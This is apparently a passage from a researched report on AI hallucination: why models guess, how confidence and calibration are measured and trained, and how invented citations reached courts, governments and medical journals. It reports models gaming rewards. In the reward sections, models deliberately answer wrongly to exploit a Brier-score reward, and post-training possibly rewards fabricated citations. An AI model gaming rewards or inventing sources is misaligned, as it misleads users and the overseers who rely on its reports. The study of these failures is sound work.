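An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), limits its claim of inevitability to calibrated models. A pretrained model that matches its training text well will produce errors, but developers don't have to release it in that state.

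OpenAI's simple counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. The theorem does not rule out such a program because it abstains far more often than the training text does, which makes *δ* large.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what a system that never errs may have to give up. Logicians have long known that no computer program can answer "yes" to every statement provable in standard arithmetic and "no" to every statement refutable in it. A program that is never wrong must therefore decline some questions that do have a provable answer. This is a worst-case limit in formal mathematics and can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot will err. For a leaflet with 40 claims, nearly all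 of them in the hospital's guideline, abstaining would leave only a few marked gaps for the pharmacist to fill in.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that better incentives could produce such a system. They argue that a transformer must always produce some continuation and has no internal state that represents knowing or not knowing, so training could at most teach it to write "I don't know" as one more phrase. They propose separate software that checks answers against a trusted source and makes the system abstain when the source doesn't support them.

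The evidence doesn't support the strong claim that hallucination is inevitable. A model can also continue a prompt with "I don't know," and GPT-5-mini gave such replies often enough on SimpleQA to avoid most of o4-mini's errors. Nguyen and colleagues found signals that identify unanswerable questions much better than chance. But the models in both experiments still answered many questions they should have declined, so there is a case for an outside check whether or not hallucination is inevitable.

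*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that basic limits guarantee some hallucinations and scoring that rewards guesses adds more. This is a fair description of models that try to answer everything, but it is too strong for a system that may abstain.

### How much the scoring explains

The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores favour models that guess, but not that those scores made the models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that they did, because developers use test scores to choose their data, methods and models. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models under different scoring rules to test it.

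Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared versions of the same models before and after post-training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in the three original pretrained ones. Naboulsi also built an automatic scorer that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether they existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

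We would expect these results if training rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to cite sources they couldn't recall. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant shows that a reward can have this effect, although that reward was for user satisfaction, not test scores.

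Changing the incentives would also not fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that, in one open model, wording about incentives changed the mix of errors more than the number of correct answers. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues found that, with the consistency check on, telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Another objection is that customers may not want a model that admits ignorance. In OpenAI's earlier figures, a version of GPT-5-mini abstained on about half of the questions. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter's response: "Nobody would use something that did that". Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If customers choose that way, developers will have a reason to build models that guess even after the tests change.

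How much guessing harms the user depends on how much the model knows. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so each extra right answer came with almost ten extra wrong ones. A quiz player might accept that, but a hospital would do better leaving those answers blank, as long as the draft shows the pharmacist where the blanks are.

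## What a model's confidence is worth

A model can leave a blank for the pharmacist only if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. An editor could use the same information to check the doubtful claims first. Whether this works depends on what "confidence" means. Researchers use the word for three different things, and most drafts show only one of them.

### Three kinds of confidence

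Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the words it writes. When it reaches the dose in "Take one 5 mg tablet", it assigns a probability to "5" and to every alternative. These probabilities apply to the wording, so they can be low even when the claim is true. "Twice a day", "two times daily" and "morning and evening" mean much the same, and the model divides the probability among them. Users also seldom see these numbers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could get them for only one of the three models it tested.

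Stated confidence is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The model writes "90%" token by token, like any other text, and the number need not match the model's token probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared the two in four models and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

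Tone, or how sure the prose sounds, is the only sign of a model's confidence that most editors see. In a patient leaflet, tone comes mainly from the genre. Leaflets give plain instructions, so a model will write "Take one tablet twice a day" whether the dose was nearly certain or close to a guess.

A model's tone is a weak guide to its accuracy, even when the model is free to hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compares wording with accuracy on exam questions. GPT-4o got 15% of its strongly worded answers wrong, and two Llama models got 39% and 49% wrong. Those figures partly reflect how often each model erred overall, so comparing each model's strongly and weakly worded answers is more telling. The Llama models were about equally accurate in both cases, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure. GPT-4o's strongly worded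 answers were also wrong more often in Mandarin (18%) than in English (11%), which matters to a hospital that publishes translations.

### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, about 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. To compute the calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model states 90% confidence for each of ten answers and gets six right, its calibration error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

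The Brier score measures the error on each answer as (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages these errors. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, each of the six right answers has an error of 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones 0.81, for a score of 0.33. Had the model stated 60% for all ten, it would have scored 0.24. Stating 50% every time, which gives no indication of whether an answer is right or wrong, always scores 0.25, which is still better than the model's 0.33.

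If a model states confidence *c* and its true chance of being right is *q*, its expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². Here the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.09. The second term is zero when *c* equals *q*, so stating the true chance gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

Besides calibration, an editor needs confidence scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones. The model that stated 60% for everything had no calibration error, but an editor couldn't use its scores to find the four wrong answers. Discrimination measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half.

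| Confidence stated for ten answers, six of them right | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the six right, 10% for the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model in the last row is by far the most useful to an editor, even though its calibration error is higher than that of the model above it. If a developer reports only a low calibration error, the model may be giving every claim the same confidence score.

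### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

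That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether an answer they were given was true or hallucinated.

Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another in which only the difficulty changes. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real probability from American life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. From the easiest version to the hardest, the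 real chance fell by 82 percentage points, but the stated confidence fell by only 46.

The researchers attribute this to noise. Stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, as it is in people.

The models sold as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on the life-expectancy questions. Their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48. This is encouraging, but the wording of these questions shows how hard they are, since a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year range. A question about a rare drug interaction may look no harder than one about a common painkiller, so the model has to detect that it never learned the answer.

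The study also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because the researchers had no rule for scoring them. It also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### Whether the model knows more than it states

A model's stated confidence may be unreliable because the model has no better internal estimate, or because it reports a good estimate badly. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that bad reporting is at least part of the problem. They turned SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, into a multiple-choice test. They then compared four models' stated confidence with the models' token probabilities for the chosen answer.

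Raw token probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers recalibrated them on 1,000 separate questions by dividing the model's internal scores by a constant. The best constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would turn a raw probability of 99% into about 75% in a choice between two answers. After the correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.046.

This correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Even so, the token probabilities separated them better than the stated confidence did. Their scores varied a lot between models, with 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for the smaller Gemma 3.

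In an additional analysis of three models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probability. The two studies don't conflict, because Michael and colleagues did not recalibrate the probabilities and their models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, so its probability no longer measures doubt about the answer.

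The models also use their internal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues changed the activity inside Gemma 3 to resemble its activity on questions where its confidence was high or low. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and on 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Between these settings, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. This confidence signal therefore strongly affects whether the model answers, but is only a rough guide to whether the answer is right.

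A model that abstains based on a rough confidence signal can lose many correct answers. When GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain and was warned that some questions might have no correct answer, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. It made 229 fewer errors but also gave 337 fewer correct answers.

### How training can damage calibration

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Training on human preferences also rewards the answers that raters prefer. For example, a rater who doesn't know the correct dose might compare "The dose is 5 mg" with "The dose is probably 5 mg, but check the guideline". If raters usually choose the first, training rewards certainty whether or not the dose is correct, and the model learns to sound sure and to state high confidence figures.

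Michael and colleagues, citing research from 2023, say only that such training might increase overconfidence. They did not compare models before and after it. Liang and colleagues did observe the mechanism in a shopping assistant, where a reward for user satisfaction changed the model's claims far more than its internal probabilities.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix a model's poorly calibrated confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point regardless of the stated confidence, the reward doesn't push the model to change that number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the numbers clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

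### Rewarding honest confidence

Several methods from 2026 make the reward depend on the confidence a model states. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model 2*p* − *p*² points for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is its stated confidence. If its chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.27 points by stating 90% and 0.36 by stating 60%.

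On factual questions, this training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident, with a confidence above 70%, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Accuracy hardly moved, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the model now reported low confidence in most of its errors.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker where its reasoning became uncertain. This would be more useful to an editor than a single confidence score for the whole answer, because it shows where to look. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers containing a marker rose from 38% to 59%, which still left 41% without a warning.

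In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that a badly designed reward can train a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most −0.24 if it tries to answer correctly. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to do this selectively on realistic question sets.

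Adding a point for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose if the point is large enough. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, more than a deliberate error. But if the designer triples the weight of the Brier term, an honest answer with a 30% chance earns 0.3 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.33, less than a deliberate error. In general, the incentive disappears only if the Brier term weighs no more than the point for correctness. Guo and colleagues' reward meets this condition because it gives the two equal weight.

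Even with a sound reward, a model learns only from the confidence levels it states during training. If it almost never states 30%, it rarely learns that 30% would have earned a higher reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model with such a reward and found that its stated confidence still clustered at a few high values. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier mathematics test and a harder one, while its average confidence fell by 9.7%.

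To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is set halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target. Adding this stage before reward training improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried, at about the same accuracy.

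### Rewarding abstention

A hospital may prefer no answer to a doubtful one with a low confidence score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to accept a confidence target in the prompt, such as 0.9, and to abstain unless its chance of being right is above that target. Higher targets bring larger penalties for errors during training, so at a target of 0.9 the model loses 9 points for a wrong answer.

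Earlier attempts at this failed, which He and colleagues attribute to the way training rescales rewards. The usual algorithm has the model answer a question several times, then rescales the rewards for those answers to a standard spread. If half of the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the larger penalty has no additional effect. He and colleagues removed the rescaling and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training.

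When a small model was told to aim for 90% accuracy instead of 10%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49% across eight sets of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Prompts can have a similar effect without new training. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that a right answer was worth 1 point, an error −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also asked for its confidence and added principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The model then answered 56% of questions about obscure facts instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were false fell from 53% to 36%. Under that scoring, answering earns more points on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so a well-calibrated model that followed the rule would have been wrong in less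 than 30% of its answers.

The researchers then made the model guess wherever it had abstained, which showed that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. A simpler instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure brought false answers down to 22%, but the model then answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of its right answers. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered almost nothing.

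A prompt's exact wording can also matter a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence, but the wording that had worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3. They had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A prompt that gets one model to leave blanks where it should therefore needs to be tested again when the hospital switches models.

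### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, as a share of all the questions it didn't get right.

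Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The company's late-October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives the other three rates in this table. The last two columns apply each rate to 40 questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Admissions of not knowing |
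|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 22 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 |

The blood-thinner leaflet also has 40 claims, but most of them are in the guideline, and the model would get many of the others right from memory. The 59% rate matters only for the rest, such as the clinic's phone number, so it doesn't mean that 24 claims would be false.

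A low guessing rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and guessed on 59% of the other five would make about three errors, while one that got 40 right and guessed on 11% of the other 60 would make about seven. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but it also has the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Progress is hard to measure from these figures. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate on a difficult question than to answer it correctly. But in October 2026 the company removed some questions, added others and corrected faulty ones, so if a model's rate differs before and after that date, the revised test may be the reason.

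Scores that take confidence into account are becoming more common. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its main ranking, and avoiding guesses 5%. Since November, Artificial Analysis (2026) has also scored each question in a separate ranking, the Decision Index, from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below, and the model's confidence moves the score within each half. This gives developers who want to do well on the index a reason to work on calibration, which scoring accuracy alone did not.

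### What an editor may infer

Fluent prose can make a reviewer less suspicious, so an editor should ignore a draft's tone when deciding what to check. The model's stated confidence is more useful. The editor can ask the model to rate its confidence in each claim as a number, then check the lowest-rated claims first.

Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and set aside the least confident 44%. That group contained 66% of the errors, whereas a random 44% would have contained about 44% of them. For every 100 answers, an editor who caught every error in that group would find about 35, and another 18 would remain among the 56 answers that the model was surest of. The questions were much harder than most claims in a leaflet, so a leaflet would normally contain far fewer errors, but some would still be among the confident claims.

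Reviewers should also consider harm when deciding what to check first. If a model's confidence is 95% for a dose and 60% for a parking charge, and those numbers are right, the charge is eight times as likely to be wrong. But a wrong dose would plainly do more than eight times as much harm, so they should check the dose first.

A model's confidence scores are less reliable as probabilities than as a way to rank claims. If 40 claims had an average stated confidence of 88%, the editor would expect about five errors, but with the gap between confidence and accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured, there would be eight. The ranking is also of little use when a model gives nearly every claim 95%.

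Some errors won't have a low confidence number. If the hospital's guideline misprints the dose, a model that copies it correctly can reasonably give it a high number. A missing warning about painkillers gets no number, because the draft contains no claim to rate. The pharmacist can check claims with high numbers later, but still has to check them.

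## Published errors and the checks that failed

False statements from AI drafts have reached courts, governments, bookshops and medical journals, often even though someone was responsible for checking them. For each case it helps to ask what was false, who should have checked it, which check failed, who found the error and what followed.

### An asylum brief with invented cases

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of court cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Courts have dealt with many similar briefs since. *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explains in unusual detail how one of them came to be filed.

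A brief for a family seeking asylum cited two cases that do not exist and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. A second brief in the same appeal cited real cases on subjects those cases do not cover.

The law firm employed graduates who were not yet licensed lawyers to write its legal arguments. It banned them from using AI and told them to check every citation. A licensed lawyer reviewed and signed the brief, but he and a colleague told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing, and no licensed lawyer had read the cited cases. Only the writer was supposed to check the citations, so if the writer skipped that step, no later step at the firm would have caught an invented case.

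The opposing government lawyers did not mention the false citations in their reply. The colleague found the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. The firm then filed a correction that called them typographical errors and replaced them with real cases that had similar names. "Lay v. Holder", for example, became *Lai v. Holder*, with a different year and volume number. Neither replacement supported the sentence it was attached to, which is harder to spot than an invented case.

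The correction also left out the invented quotations, which the judges found themselves. They then looked at two other briefs by the same lawyer and found more nonexistent cases. One of these, "Eduardo v. Garland", appeared with the same invented volume and page number as in the asylum brief, so someone at the firm may have copied it from one brief to another.

At the hearing, the colleague denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Both lawyers later said it was probable. The family won the appeal, but the court fined both lawyers and suspended them from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had not been open about the source of the errors. The firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief its graduates write.

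### Corrections that kept the error

A Nevada case went wrong in a similar way, even though the other side had explained what was false. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling at length. A local lawyer and six lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group, represented a woman who was suing several brothels. The local lawyer used AI on a motion to reconsider an earlier decision, and the NCOSE lawyers were supposed to double-check his citations.

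A defendant, Bistro, replied that some of the motion's sources did not exist, some quotations were not in the cases cited, and other cases did not support the points they were cited for. The woman's lawyers dismissed these objections as quibbling, and their next brief also contained misquotations. The NCOSE lawyers admitted receiving a request to review a draft of that brief, which mentioned Bistro's objections, but they had not read the objections themselves.

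Bistro objected again, and about a month later the woman's lawyers filed a corrected motion, drafted by one of the NCOSE lawyers. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, quotes the judge on what was still wrong with it. It cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and a real one, *Marcum*, for a point that *Marcum* does not address. The motion cited both to support its claim that under Nevada law a contract obtained by a threat is void from the start, rather than valid until the injured person cancels it. The woman's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law that said so.

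The claim in that motion had no support, so a better citation could not have fixed it. The judge struck the false filings, refused to reconsider his decision, and ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

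In all three cases, the lawyers corrected the wording that someone had complained about but did not go back to the sources. The same could happen with the blood-thinner leaflet. If the pharmacist finds that one of its six references is invented, somebody has to read the replacement study and then open the other five.

A second lawyer's signature did not prevent false citations in a trademark case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. A local lawyer signed a motion alongside a lawyer from New York without reading the cases it cited. At least eight of the citations were false, and the judge's staff caught them.

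### Reports for governments

The consulting firm Deloitte had to correct two reports in 2025. The Australian government had paid about A$440,000 for the first, a review of a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that do not exist and quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it cited. Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the government could have checked them before publishing it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. He had never heard of one of the invented books, which was attributed to a colleague in his field. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a tool based on GPT-4o.

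The other report was a health care staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. The Independent, a local news site, found that the plan cited papers that did not exist. Deloitte replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and had not used it to write the report.

Deloitte stood by its findings in both countries. Those findings may have been right, since a consultant can reach a sound conclusion and add a bad reference afterwards. But a government that reads only the report can't tell whether a recommendation is based on a real study or an invented one.

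In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that several of the cited studies did not exist, partly by asking the scientists named as their authors. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. Some of the web addresses in the original contained a label that OpenAI's software adds to citations. This is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT for at least part of the reference list, but the government did not confirm it.

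### Invented quotations

A quotation should be among the easiest claims to check, because the writer can look up the original or ask the speaker. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article after Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. The site's editor said an AI tool had generated them.

Three months later the New York Times found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI is changing people's sense of reality. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments. The disclosure didn't tell readers which quotations to doubt. The book had a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize winner and endorsements from well-known journalists.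 People who write forewords do not normally check quotations, though a reader might assume that somebody of that standing had. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and called the episode a warning about AI-assisted research.

### Counting the court cases

These cases show how checks fail, but not how often. For court documents, the usual source is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out cases in which one party merely accused the other.

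The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

New cases may have peaked. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doubts that hallucinations are a major problem for the courts.

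Part of that fall could disappear, because Charlotin will probably find more decisions from recent months. He seems to have added more than 200 decisions from before 2026 after that year began. The four figures add up to 1,390, which would leave 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database had only 712 at the end of 2025. A fall in invented cases also wouldn't prove a fall in unsupported claims, which the Ninth Circuit thinks both lawyers and judges are more likely to miss.

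Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no colleague to check their work. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn counted 160 such cases in the United States up to October 2025, and 114 that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices behind the lawyers' filings, half were lawyers working alone, another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and two had more than 1,000. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than other lawyers.

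Despite its name, the AI Hallucination Cases database also includes cases in which AI use is not confirmed. One version of the page lists 50 decisions dated from 13 to 26 January 2026. The "AI tool" is given as "Implied" for 42 of them, "Unidentified" for six, and ChatGPT for two. A judge who cannot find a cited case has good reason to suspect AI, but people also mistype citations and copy them from unreliable places. One of the 50 entries lists a judge in India as the user of AI, with four invented cases.

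Other counts use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number rising each year. Adding such totals would count some cases twice.

All these records omit errors that nobody caught. The invented cases in the asylum brief might easily have gone unnoticed, because both sides had asked the court to decide the appeal without a hearing. They came to light only because the judges refused and a lawyer had to prepare. An error can also go unrecorded if the parties settle, or if the judge ignores the citation and decides the case on other grounds.

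A count of filings with errors doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out the filings without errors. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, tried to measure a rate with software that checked case citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They expected a jump in invalid citations after chatbots arrived but found none. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before lawyers had chatbots.

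AI may still have caused harm. If chatbots had added one invented case to every 1,000 citations, the share of defective citations would have risen from 6% to 6.1%. That would be hard to notice, even though courts would have received a great many invented cases. Sobel and colleagues also stress how difficult it is to tell a hallucination from a human slip in a collection of that size. An invented case is more harmful than a wrong page number, which usually still leads the judge to the right case.

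Their result shows that lawyers were filing faulty citations long before ChatGPT, and that colleagues and courts let most of them through.

### Fabricated references in science

Scientific papers are easier to audit because software can search databases of most published research for every reference in millions of papers. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, led the largest audit of medical papers. He began it after an AI tool he had used to tidy the grammar and formatting of a paper inserted a reference to a study that does not exist. Topaz missed the error, but the journal asked him about it before publication, Bove reports.

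Topaz and colleagues then examined 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and published the results in The Lancet. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the method. Software compared the 97.1 million references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, with the records in PubMed and three other databases. The researchers classed a reference as fabricated if it failed this comparison and none of the databases contained the study, and as an ordinary error if the study existed but the reference gave the wrong identifier.

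An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Most of the affected papers contained one or two. In the worst example Topaz describes in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, 18 of 30 references were fake.

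The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, but the audit could not determine the cause. As *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) also points out, some of the references may come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. But fraud existed before 2024, so if it were the cause, we would still need to explain why it grew tenfold in three years.

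The audit probably missed many fabrications. A study that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. The researchers excluded about 28 million references that had no identifier. They also estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they had failed to flag.

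Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched by title rather than identifier for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and measured the share that matched no known work. Some references always failed to match, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles, but the share was fairly steady until late 2022. They treated that earlier level as ordinary error and any excess as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a large archive of medical journals and 1.91% on SSRN, a site where social scientists and lawyers post papers before journals review them. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections they studied would have gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

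| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
| What counts | A reference that no database contains | The rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 |
| Can it identify the faulty references? | Yes | No, it estimates only their number |
| Rate in medical journals, late 2025 | About 0.013% of references | About 0.27% of references |

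The 0.013% is Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025, 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, divided by an average of 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is about 20 times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from the references without identifiers, where one would expect most fabrications to be. Some of it could come from Zhao and colleagues' method, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also count as hallucination. However, they found more unmatched references in papers whose wording showed signs of AI, as one would expect if AI were the main cause.

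Audits can go wrong if researchers trust their software too much. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any publication. After a reader queried the figures, İlter went back to the papers' source files. The software had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces and stray text made real identifiers look false. None of the 939 flagged citations turned out to be fabricated.

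The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, most of them in papers that the first version had failed to read at all. Nine of the 13 mixed parts of real publications. Two had the correct identifier of a real paper but invented authors and an altered title, so someone who only clicked on the link would have found a genuine paper and missed the fabrication.

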